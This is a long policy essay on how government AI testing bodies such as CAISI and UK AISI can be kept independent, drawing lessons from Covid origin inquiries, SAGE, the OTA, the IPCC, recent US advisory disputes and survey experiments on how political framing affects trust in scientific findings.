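China's government treated the lack of proof about the virus's origin as a reason to demand investigations abroad, while withholding records that could have cleared its own laboratories. Its officials promoted the theory that imported frozen food had brought the virus into China. In July 2021 they rejected WHO's plan for a second phase of research, which would have included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. In April 2025 a Chinese government white paper suggested that the virus might have appeared first in the United States.

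The Trump administration treated the same lack of proof as a sign of guilt. That April the White House had replaced the government's Covid information website with a page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin. It used the page to attack Fauci, WHO and the Biden administration as well as China, so the accusation served a partisan purpose at home and a strategic one abroad.

China obstructed the inquiry more than the United States did. It controlled most of the evidence and withheld it. The United States published far more, but its officials presented low-confidence judgements as settled. Both governments could maintain their positions only while the question stayed open, since a confirmed answer would have embarrassed at least one of them. When American officials announce that the answer is known, they also give China an excuse not to cooperate, because it can say that the inquiry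 has prejudged the result.

### Viruses and models

Like WHO's experts, UK AISI and CAISI need the consent of the party they are investigating. But WHO's group was more open about refusals. It published what it had asked for, which governments had not supplied all of it, and which conclusions it could not reach as a result. The British government will not say which companies' latest models its institute has tested, so readers could miss a refusal by a developer that normally submits its models. Such a refusal would be worth noticing, as would one by a normally open government.

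Investigators who are given access can also rely too much on help from the country or company they are investigating. The 2021 WHO mission got most of its data from Chinese scientists and wrote its report jointly with them. In June 2026 Anthropic promised staff and computing power to the government's testers, which creates a milder form of the same dependence. The testers may learn more with this help, but they should say which results they produced without the company.

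Governments often have to act on diseases and AI models before they can be certain. Officials decided on the Fable 5 export controls about a day after hearing of the jailbreak, and the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine before any large trial had finished. The FDA had a public legal test, and after 79 days it withdrew the authorisation in a public letter that said the test was no longer met. The Commerce Department published no such test when it imposed or lifted the Fable controls. Officials can defend a hurried decision more easily if they have said in advance what would make them reverse it.

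The largest difference from the search for the virus's origin is that AI tests can be repeated. The virus entered the human population once or a few times, in 2019, and the animals in the market are gone, so even full cooperation from China might not settle the matter now. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and rerun a public benchmark, so a government that misreported the score would risk exposure within days. With a closed model, only the developer and those it gives access can rerun a test, and only while the company keeps that version. This also limits rival bodies. The paediatricians could issue their own vaccine schedule because they could read the same studies as the CDC, but a university that doubts a secret test of an unreleased model cannot examine the test or the model.

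Repeating a safety test can show what a model does under given conditions, but not how likely the model is to cause a disaster. Officials can exploit that uncertainty as they exploited the doubts about what happened in Wuhan. An investigation of an AI accident would resemble the search for the virus's origin even more closely, because investigators would have to reconstruct a single past event from logs that belong to the company under suspicion.

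## Science advice to governments and the rules that protect it

Custom protected the CDC's weekly bulletin from political interference, but political appointees broke through that protection within months. Governments have given other scientific advisers stronger protection, such as fixed terms, seats shared between parties and a duty to publish. Politicians have since challenged several of those rules, and the results help show which ones an AI testing body would need.

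### Where science ends and policy begins

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the committees that advise American regulators and found that scientists and officials negotiate case by case where science ends and policy begins. Toxicologists can say whether a chemical causes tumours in rats, but how many tumours make it a danger to humans depends partly on how cautious the regulator wants to be. An agency may call that choice "science" to protect it from challenge, while the chemical's manufacturer calls it "policy" to reopen it. In Jasanoff's cases, the advice held up best when scientists and officials had worked out the boundary together.

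AI testing has the same grey area. A tester can measure how often a jailbreak works, but someone has to decide how often is too often. If a testing body sets that threshold and calls it a technical matter, critics will have reason to object.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes brokers, who set out several options and their likely consequences and leave the decision to the politician, from advocates, who argue for one option. Pielke accepts both roles but objects to "stealth advocacy", in which people argue for one option while claiming only to report the science. A tester who writes that a model gives real help with hacking, and then explains what a delay, a stronger filter or a restricted release would each achieve, is a broker. One who writes that the science rules out release is an advocate. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because somebody has to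 choose which options to include.

### SAGE and "following the science"

SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, is a panel that the British government's chief scientific adviser convenes in a crisis. It has no statutory basis and no permanent members. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science", usually meaning SAGE's advice.

The phrase made ministers' choices look like the scientists' choices. SAGE did not advise on the economic harm a lockdown would do, and ministers took that advice from elsewhere without publishing it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard 166 witnesses on the decisions of Britain's four governments, according to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. It found that leaving the economic advice unpublished gave the misleading impression that SAGE's advice was the only basis for decisions. The Inquiry's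 summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), adds that this impression may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts suffered.

Ministers' claim to be only following the science also made the scientists' mistakes more damaging. The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told the Covid Inquiry they had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections. Such errors are ordinary with a new virus, but ministers who have made that claim cannot easily explain why they need to change course.

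At first the government kept SAGE's minutes and membership secret. In April 2020 *The Guardian* reported that the Prime Minister's chief political adviser, Dominic Cummings, had attended its meetings. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, then set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which met in public. The government published its first large batch of minutes at the end of May, more than two months after the first lockdown began.

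Publishing SAGE's minutes proved useful that autumn. On 21 September SAGE listed a short national lockdown among the measures that ministers should consider introducing immediately. Prime Minister Boris Johnson chose milder restrictions. The minutes, published on 12 October, hours after he had announced a system of local tiers, showed that he had departed from the advice. He was entitled to do so, since he had to weigh drawbacks that SAGE did not. After that, nobody could plausibly say that the government simply did what the scientists told it. But the minutes came out three weeks after the meeting, too late for outsiders to use them while he was deciding.

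Openness about methods helped the scientists themselves. A model from Imperial College London had influenced Britain's March 2020 lockdown, and critics called its code unreliable. The team had not released the code when ministers relied on the model. After a version was published, the Cambridge researcher Stephen Eglen ran it and reproduced the main results. This did not prove the model's assumptions right, but it answered the charge that the numbers came from faulty software.

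In *Core UK decision-making and political governance*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that governments publish technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters "at the earliest opportunity" during an emergency, along with the minutes of expert groups, unless there are good reasons not to. It also recommends a register of experts from all four nations, which would make it harder to draw a panel from one small group. Publishing the economic advice matters as much as publishing quickly, because readers who see only the scientific advice will misjudge why ministers acted.

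### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972 to advise it on subjects such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. Its board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, appointed the director for a six-year term. The office's reports usually set out options without recommending one. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that this structure made the office neutral, because it served committees led by rivals and could not risk offending either side.

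The Office of Technology Assessment faced its hardest test in 1984, when it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter that was very sceptical about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Few government scientists could have published such criticism of a president's favourite project. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the outside experts whom the office asked to review it found no reason to withdraw it, and it stayed in print.

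Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, though it never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. Republicans had won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising smaller government, and closing the OTA, which cost about $22 million a year, let them cut Congress's own budget. Some conservatives thought the office leaned left, and members of both parties complained that its reports took too long. A few Republicans, notably Amo Houghton of New York, fought to save it.

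Bipartisan control therefore protected what the office wrote but did not protect the office from being abolished. Because it had been careful to please everyone, many members found it useful but hardly any considered it essential. CAISSI, at $10 million a year, would be an even smaller budget item to cut.

### The IPCC and approval line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control over the text. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve the short summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

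The most detailed study of how government review affects IPCC summaries is *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues. They compared successive drafts and found that review and approval generally made the summaries longer, which doesn't fit the common suspicion that delegates mainly delete bad news.

Governments do delete findings on some subjects from the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which were relevant to who should pay for cuts. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that delegates rejected whatever clashed with their positions in the treaty negotiations, and that the only way to get his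 section of the summary approved was to remove almost 75% of it. The chapter itself did not change, so anyone can compare it with the summary to see what the governments removed.

Governments approve every sentence of the IPCC's summary, so they can hardly disown it later. The International AI Safety Report instead left the text to its writers, and the United States declined to back the second edition. A joint report by several testing bodies could use the IPCC's arrangement for its summary, provided that the scientists keep control of the full text and publish it. The arrangement would be a bad model for one government reporting on its own industry, because there would be no rival delegation to object.

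Governments also elect the IPCC's chair. In 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House whether it could have the chair, Robert Watson, replaced. Watson stayed until his term ended the following year, when he stood for re-election and lost to a candidate backed by the United States.

### American advice since 2025

In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists to write a report on climate change, shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 who were working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). All five were known for doubting mainstream conclusions. Their group, the Climate Working Group, published its report that July and questioned how severe global warming would be. On the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)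 used the report to support a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. The EPA's vehicle emission limits depend on that finding.

Wright wrote in the foreword that he had not controlled the authors' conclusions. That may well be true, since he had chosen all the authors and so had no need to control what they concluded.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 forbids this kind of arrangement, and was one of the laws that later stopped Kennedy's vaccine committee. It requires advisory committees to work in the open, publish their materials and have a balanced membership, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Court Orders Trump Administration to Release Records of Secret Group*. The Union and the Environmental Defense Fund sued in August 2025. The Energy Department disbanded the group, and its lawyers eventually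 stopped contesting the claim that it broke the transparency rules. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that Judge William Young then gave the department two weeks to hand over the group's records.

Young ruled on 30 January 2026 that the department had broken the law. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes his finding that the group had not merely "assembled to exchange facts or information", which would have exempted it. The group's emails were already public by then. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Judge Rules Department Of Energy’s Climate Working Group Was Illegal* cites a press report that the judge thought the case itself had largely defeated the attempt to keep them secret.

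The ruling came six months after the report, however, and by then the EPA had already used the report in its proposal. Outside scientists responded sooner. In September 2025, more than 85 of them published a detailed rebuttal, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Both groups could respond within weeks because the climate data were public.

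The next test of the same law may concern AI directly. The Associated Press reported in November that Trump had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, now sits on the council. One sceptic doesn't make a council unbalanced, but critics will look closely at the other members.

Fixed terms did not protect the members of the National Science Board, which sets policy for the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, and advises Congress and the president. By law the board has 24 part-time members with six-year terms. On 24 April 2026 Trump reportedly dismissed all of them by email. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reported that the foundation had already lost about a third of its staff and had been without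 a confirmed director for a year. According to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026), the White House gave no reason for the dismissals until the following Monday. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, suggested that Trump might want to replace the members with loyalists. The law that set their terms did not require a president to have a reason for ending them early.

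A term of office protects an official only if the law also restricts dismissal. The comptroller general's 15-year term is harder to cut short. He heads the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, and only Congress can remove him, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds that the law lists. Gene Dodaro served his full term, which ended in December 2025, even though his office found several times in the final year that the Trump administration was illegally withholding money.

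### Bills to put the American testing body into law

The most advanced proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte introduced it in June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would give CAISI a seemingly permanent place in NIST under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the whole section would expire after five years.

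| Safeguard | A case where it held | A case where it failed | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Comptroller general, to 2025 | National Science Board, 2026 | No term for the director |
| Balanced appointment | OTA's board, to 1995 | Climate Working Group, 2025 | The Commerce Secretary appoints the director |
| Publication by default | SAGE's minutes, October 2020 | SAGE's minutes, spring 2020 | The director "may" publish evaluations |
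| Open methods | Imperial's model, after the team released its code | The same model in March 2020 | The centre must publish its standards and its definition of a covered model |
| Outside review | OTA's missile defence paper, 1984 | Climate report, which the EPA used at once | None of its evaluations |
| Statutory basis | Advisory committee law, 2026 | OTA's closure, 1995 | Yes, for five years |

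The bill would have prevented little of what happened to CAISI in 2026. A Commerce Secretary could no longer rename the body in a press release, but he could still dismiss a director after four days. The bill would improve matters by letting the director, rather than the White House, decide whether to publish. But the director would have no fixed term, and might be dismissed for defying an instruction to stop publishing. The bill also doesn't require anyone to give reasons for withholding a report or to list the models tested.

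Its confidentiality clause could also worsen the imbalance between reports on Chinese and American models, because information a developer gives the centre could not become public without the developer's consent. A narrower clause could protect trade secrets and still let the centre publish its own test scores after a model's release.

The bill contains some useful protection. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, and the Commerce Secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, priorities and staffing gaps. But the bill would also write CAISI's promotional duty into law by giving the centre the job of ensuring American leadership in AI.

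The committee disagreed more about money than about independence. The bill authorises $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment and another to lift a limit of 15 on specially paid technical experts. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money each year, as the OTA found.

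Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licenses, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Fees would make CAISI less vulnerable to annual funding votes but more dependent on the companies it tests. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the draft would also move CAISI out of NIST and give it a "quasi-regulatory" role. The Cato Institute notes that these provisions would lapse after three years, so a later Congress could end CAISI by not renewing them.

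In February 2026, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill to authorise CAISI within NIST (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). Another bill would put testing, some of it classified, in the Energy Department. Those tests would cover loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's laboratories have long experience with dangerous secrets. But the Climate Working Group was also an Energy Department project, so moving the tests there without new rules on appointment and publication would not make them more independent.

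Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. Obernolte hopes to pass a bill on CAISI before they take over on 3 January 2027, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. Some Democrats want stricter rules. Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any law that limited the president's control over the testers would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

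### What independence can cost

An independent testing body may have less access to AI models. New York state has started its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and access to a $500 million computing partnership. The programme is independent of the White House, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. For now, its researchers cannot examine a dangerous model before it is released to the public.

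Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objects more generally that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill with the Republican Mike Lawler would require developers to give the NSA a powerful model for 30 days before release, or 60 if the agency asked for an extension. Developers could then generally release the model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations. This would solve the problem of access, since no company could refuse. But it would also put the most important tests in an agency that keeps almost everything secret, so readers would have to trust that the agency was fair.

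A testing body could also lose influence by keeping its distance from government. UK AISI's findings reach the Prime Minister's office quickly because its leaders have worked there. A more distant body might write excellent reports that ministers read too late, which was a complaint members of Congress made about the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

The need for clearances is a weaker reason for political control than Gottheimer's argument suggests. Staff with clearances at the Government Accountability Office audit secret programmes, and the office does not answer to the president. Someone can hold a clearance without owing their job to the official whose policy they are testing. A testing body needs the government to give it the model, the secret information and a hearing, and a law could guarantee all three while giving the director a term that ministers cannot cut short. Publication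 is a harder problem, because an independent tester with secret knowledge still cannot tell the public everything.

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has collected several proposals that try to combine access with outside checks. Its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes one that would keep the June executive order's classified tests but add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the partners who get early access to a model.

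Another of its papers, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a body to accredit and fund private evaluators. The developer usually picks the evaluator and can limit its access or stop using it, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Clearinghouse funding would weaken that incentive, though whoever appointed its board would need watching too. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announces an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, which would also bring in outsiders to check developers' work, with civil penalties for companies that break the rules.

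## How political framing changes belief in a finding

Laws on appointment and publication can protect the people who run a test, but a voter may still reject an honest finding if she hears it from a politician she dislikes. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic. In each one, researchers described the same plan, vaccine or journal to all participants, but randomly varied its political associations and compared the answers. Randomising let them isolate the effect of those associations, which an ordinary poll can't do.

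### Politicians and experts as endorsers

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports the widest of these experiments, which covered Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. In August 2020, the researchers asked 12,955 people to rate a plan for managing the pandemic. Some read a plan that put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, and others one that put the economy first, with a six-month lockdown. The researchers attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the WHO.

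People rated plans from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). They gave a plan 1.00 on average when their own side proposed it and 0.66 when the other side did. The same plans averaged 0.99 with experts' names on them and 0.93 with a coalition's, nearly as high as when people's own side proposed them. But which side proposed a plan changed its average rating by only a third of a point. The content of the plan mattered more than twice as much, with the public health plan averaging 1.26 and the economic one 0.49.

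The party labels had the largest effects in Sweden and Italy. The American effect was not significantly larger than the average, and there was almost no effect in Britain, so the results don't fit very well with the idea that Americans are exceptional or that people everywhere respond this way. Flores and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 2,463 of their American participants that autumn about plans for sharing vaccines between countries. They recruited from online panels, and four of their seven countries were Western and individualistic.

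Supporting a policy is also different from believing a finding, since someone can accept the experts' figures on infections and still oppose an 18-month lockdown. Scott Bokemper and colleagues at Yale came closer to measuring belief when they asked 5,014 American adults how confident they were in a Covid vaccine's safety and effectiveness. They ran the survey in September 2020, before the United States had authorised any Covid vaccine. Cummings (2020) reports the early results in *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows*. When the endorsement came from Anthony Fauci instead of President Trump, willingness to take the vaccine was 14.1 percentage points higher, at roughly 36% compared with 22%, and confidence in it was 41% higher.

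Those averages combine opposite reactions to Trump. His endorsement raised Republicans' confidence about as much as Fauci's did, sharply lowered Democrats' confidence and had no effect on independents. Fauci persuaded people in every group, but whether he supported or opposed the vaccine mattered four times as much to Democrats as to Republicans. KFF's *Poll* (2020), from the same month, suggests that experts can lose a nonpartisan reputation. It found that Republicans were less likely to trust Fauci and Democrats were less likely to trust Deborah Birx, although both advised the same White House.

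### Approval dates and countries of origin

Bokemper's team also varied the date on which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve the vaccine. Approval a week before the presidential election, rather than a week after, cut willingness to get vaccinated within three months by 4.2 points. Among Democrats the drop was 8.2 points, a quarter of those willing. The University of Washington's *Timing of COVID-19 Vaccine Approval and Endorsement by Public Figures* (2021) found that people with high confidence in vaccines generally were especially sensitive to the political context. These people normally relied on the approval process, and many had begun to doubt it. 62% of Americans told KFF they worried that political pressure would make the FDA rush.

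*Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) compared how a vaccine's political and medical features affected people's choices. In July 2020, 1,971 American adults each made five choices, and each time they could pick one of two imaginary vaccines, whose features varied at random, or refuse both.

| Difference between vaccines | Change in the chance of choosing it |
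|---|---|
| 90% effective instead of 50% | +16 points |
| 70% effective instead of 50% | +7 points |
| Severe side effects in 1 in a million people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 points |
| CDC recommends it instead of Trump | +9 points |
| WHO recommends it instead of Trump | +6 points |
| Biden recommends it instead of Trump | +2 points (not statistically significant) |
| Emergency authorisation instead of full approval | −3 points |
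| Made in Britain instead of the United States | −4 points |
| Made in China instead of the United States | −13 points |

Chinese origin reduced Americans' acceptance of a vaccine almost as much as raising its effectiveness from 50% to 90% increased it. When participants rated each vaccine separately, the two effects were about equal. This is the closest the pandemic research comes to strategic framing, and it suggests that a Chinese product needs a much better test result than an American one for Americans to accept it as readily.

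The experiment doesn't show why participants responded as they did. They learned how effective each vaccine was but not who had measured it. Some may have doubted the figure for a Chinese vaccine, and others may have believed it but disliked buying from China. The experiment also compared every recommendation with Trump's, so the nine-point gap could mean that the CDC's recommendation helped, that Trump's hurt, or both.

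### When the source takes a side

In those experiments, politicians associated themselves with science. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied the reverse, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsing Joe Biden in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement and the rest an announcement about the journal's new design.

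Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and these are large drops by the norms of survey research.) Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well the vaccines worked against new variants. About 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Reading about it also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, though by much less. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

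The endorsement barely changed belief in a specific finding. Zhang also showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that climate change is real and human-caused. Belief in that consensus was 0.05 standard deviations lower among Trump supporters who knew of the endorsement. This difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the margin of error allows a drop of up to about 0.16. Most Americans had made up their minds about climate change years earlier, so the journal's reputation could do little to change their belief. A source's reputation could have far more effect on belief in a claim about an AI model released last week.

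The experiment measured reactions minutes after people read the message, so nobody knows how long they lasted. It also tested only the effect of learning about an endorsement, so it doesn't show how much damage *Nature*'s endorsement did nationally. Milder political activity may do less harm. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, who found that scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating a climate policy. A testing body that recommends a delay probably risks less than one whose director endorses a candidate.

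### Replications and null results

Expert endorsements have worked in other experiments and countries. *Assessing WHO's influence* reports a similar study in Canada, Japan and the United States, in which backing from the WHO, the CDC, Oxford or the Gates Foundation made people intend to get vaccinated sooner. In Canada, the WHO's backing had about the same effect as raising the vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 90%. Each endorsement still had an effect when participants knew what the other bodies had decided. A report by researchers at four American universities, described in Northeastern University's *Scientists and doctors are more effective vaccine influencers than politicians and celebrities*, found that politicians' endorsements may even increase resistance to vaccination.

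In Somalia, by contrast, no endorsement had a measurable effect in the first survey of *Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines*. Most participants already wanted the vaccine, so an endorser had few people left to convince. That survey also did not show the negative effect of endorsements by non-state authorities that the study's title mentions.

Three in ten unvaccinated Americans had told pollsters that full FDA approval would make them more inclined to get a Covid vaccine. But after the FDA fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 23 August 2021, people got first doses at a lower rate than before, according to ContagionLive's *Did Full FDA Approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Vaccine Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations?*. The University of Utah's *How FDA approval affected vaccine uptake* (2022) summarises a study which concluded that approval did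 not sway the unvaccinated. A comparison of before and after can't rule out other causes, and the people easiest to persuade had presumably had their first dose by then. Still, anyone who uses survey answers to predict behaviour should expect the real effects to be smaller.

Evidence on behaviour is limited. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found only nine eligible studies. Each covered a single period, so none could establish cause, and all came from Europe or the United States.

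### Warranted distrust and partisan reflex

People are right to trust a finding less when they learn something that makes a false result more likely, such as the existence of emails in which political appointees tried to hold up CDC reports. A politician's praise usually isn't a reason to trust a finding less. If the testers had finished before he spoke, he can't have changed the scores, and a reader who trusts the result less merely because he likes it is making a mistake. The praise matters only as evidence of something earlier that could have skewed the result, for instance that his staff chose the questions.

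Which results readers doubt helps to show whether they are reacting to officials' motives or to their party. Suspecting officials of wanting to find danger is a reason to doubt their findings of danger, but not their findings that a system is safe. Readers who doubt both whenever the other party is involved are reacting to the party. They can also ask themselves whether they would be equally suspicious if their own side had done the same thing.

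By these standards, most of what Flores and colleagues measured was partisan reflex, since the plans were identical, though some participants may have made a reasonable guess about how the other side would carry out a plan. The reaction to the pre-election approval date is easier to defend. Participants saw no trial data, the date was one of the few clues they had, and the FDA had already had to reverse itself that year over hydroxychloroquine. Democrats reacted more strongly than others, but the experiment can't show whether they were too suspicious or Republicans too trusting.

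In Zhang's study, Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who had assumed it did. This suggests that they learned something about the journal and were not just irritated by a mention of politics. But trust in the journal's knowledge fell further than trust in its impartiality, even though an endorsement is much better evidence of the editors' political leanings than of their ignorance. Trump supporters may have reasoned that editors who were so wrong about Trump must be wrong about other things, which is coherent but a weak reason to avoid an article on vaccines.

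Commerce Secretary Lutnick's boast that "American AI dominates" should be little reason to doubt the DeepSeek scores, because CAISI had measured them before he made it. The choice of rival models and CAISI's duty to promote American AI give critics better reasons for doubt.

### What people think about AI and its regulators

Supporters of different parties disagree less about whether AI needs rules than about whom to trust with them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. In an experiment that varied the features of the rules, people on average preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. In all 50 American states, more people worry that regulation will be too weak than too strong,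 according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, which cites Stanford's AI Index Report 2026.

Party differences appear when the questions become more specific. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other voters to favour all four kinds of AI moderation it asked about, which included safety and the reduction of bias. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that in 2022 and 2023, Republican local officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of rules for deploying AI. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show that party leaders caused the differences.

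The gap is wider on trust. IT-Online reported from a Pew survey that early in Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in most of the countries it polled, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's regulation of AI. If supporting the governing party explains the US gap, the gap will reverse when the other party wins the presidency, but a survey from a single year can't test this.

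Pew Research Center also asked about foreign regulators. The table combines its *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) with its *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*.

| Whose regulation of AI | Trust it | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Own country's | 55% | 32% |
| European Union's | 53% | 34% |
| United States' | 37% | 48% |
| China's | 27% | 60% |

*Medians across 25 countries, surveyed in the first half of 2025.*

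Few of the survey's respondents can have been judging anyone's record on testing. The EU scored higher than the United States and China, yet its AI Office had no power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than a year after the survey. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* suggests more simply that people who like the EU trust it on AI, and that the same is true of the United States and China. People abroad would therefore be less inclined to trust a Chinese test, even a careful one, and might give a careless European test more credit than it deserved.

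### How far the pandemic findings transfer

Opinion on AI is less partisan, but that may not protect AI safety findings from the effects of political framing. Flores and colleagues chose to study the pandemic partly because the virus was new and people had no old party positions on it, and the labels still divided them. By August 2020 politicians had been arguing about lockdowns for months, so people may already have formed partisan views. But liberals and conservatives differed little in their overall support for the plans (0.99 against 0.85), so in this case the labels divided people more than their existing views did.

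Party signals on AI are also more mixed than they were on Covid. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, while Republicans in Congress have asked for oversight and more published tests. A Republican voter who wants to follow her party would have trouble telling where it stands. That should weaken the effect of partisan framing for now, though a single election campaign could change this.

AI testing also differs from the pandemic in ways that could make political framing matter more or less. Few voters have probably heard of the American or British testing body, and people who know nothing about a tester may rely more heavily on the politician associated with it. But AI testing doesn't require people to make a personal decision like whether to get vaccinated. The public's belief in a test matters mostly through elections and the products people choose, so a change in opinion may have little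 immediate effect. The size of the pandemic effects is therefore a poor guide, but their direction seems more likely to carry over: one party's label puts off the other party's supporters, and experts or a coalition put off fewer people.

### An experiment on AI tests

None of these AI surveys varied who reports a safety test or which party backs it, and experiments that do so are hard to find. Researchers could adapt the pandemic designs without much difficulty:

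1. Ask each participant how likely it is that a new, unnamed AI model could help someone break into a computer network.
2. Show a short test report. Chance decides whether the testers found the model dangerous, whether they work for the American government, the British government, a Chinese state institute or a university, and whether a Republican, a Democrat, both or nobody praises the report.
3. Give some participants a fact about the test itself, such as that officials changed the pass mark after seeing the scores, or that an outside laboratory got the same result.
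4. Ask for the estimate again, and offer the full report to see who wants to read it.

An experiment on how endorsements affect belief in a report needs a version in which nobody praises the report. Without it, researchers can't tell whether an endorser raises belief or merely lowers it less than another endorser does. *Endorsements vs. information*, a set of vaccine experiments, included such a comparison group.

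As explained earlier, using both verdicts would separate warranted distrust from reflexive distrust. The third step would show whether evidence of actual bias changes people's views more than a party label does. I expect it would among people who read the report, but that is a guess. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, researchers need about 390 people for each. To detect a difference of that size between the label's effects on the two parties' supporters, they need about 785 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. The full design needs several times that, but a simpler one could use a sample the size of Zhang's.

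### Four audiences

Experiments on the general public say little about people who can check a result for themselves.

| Audience | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Who ran the test, who is promoting it, and whether bodies with different interests agree | The scores and the choice of questions |
| Technical experts | Public benchmarks on open-weight models, and any settings the testers published | Held-out questions, unreleased models and classified results |
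| Developers | Any fault in their own model that the testers describe to them | Whether the testers treated rivals' models the same way |
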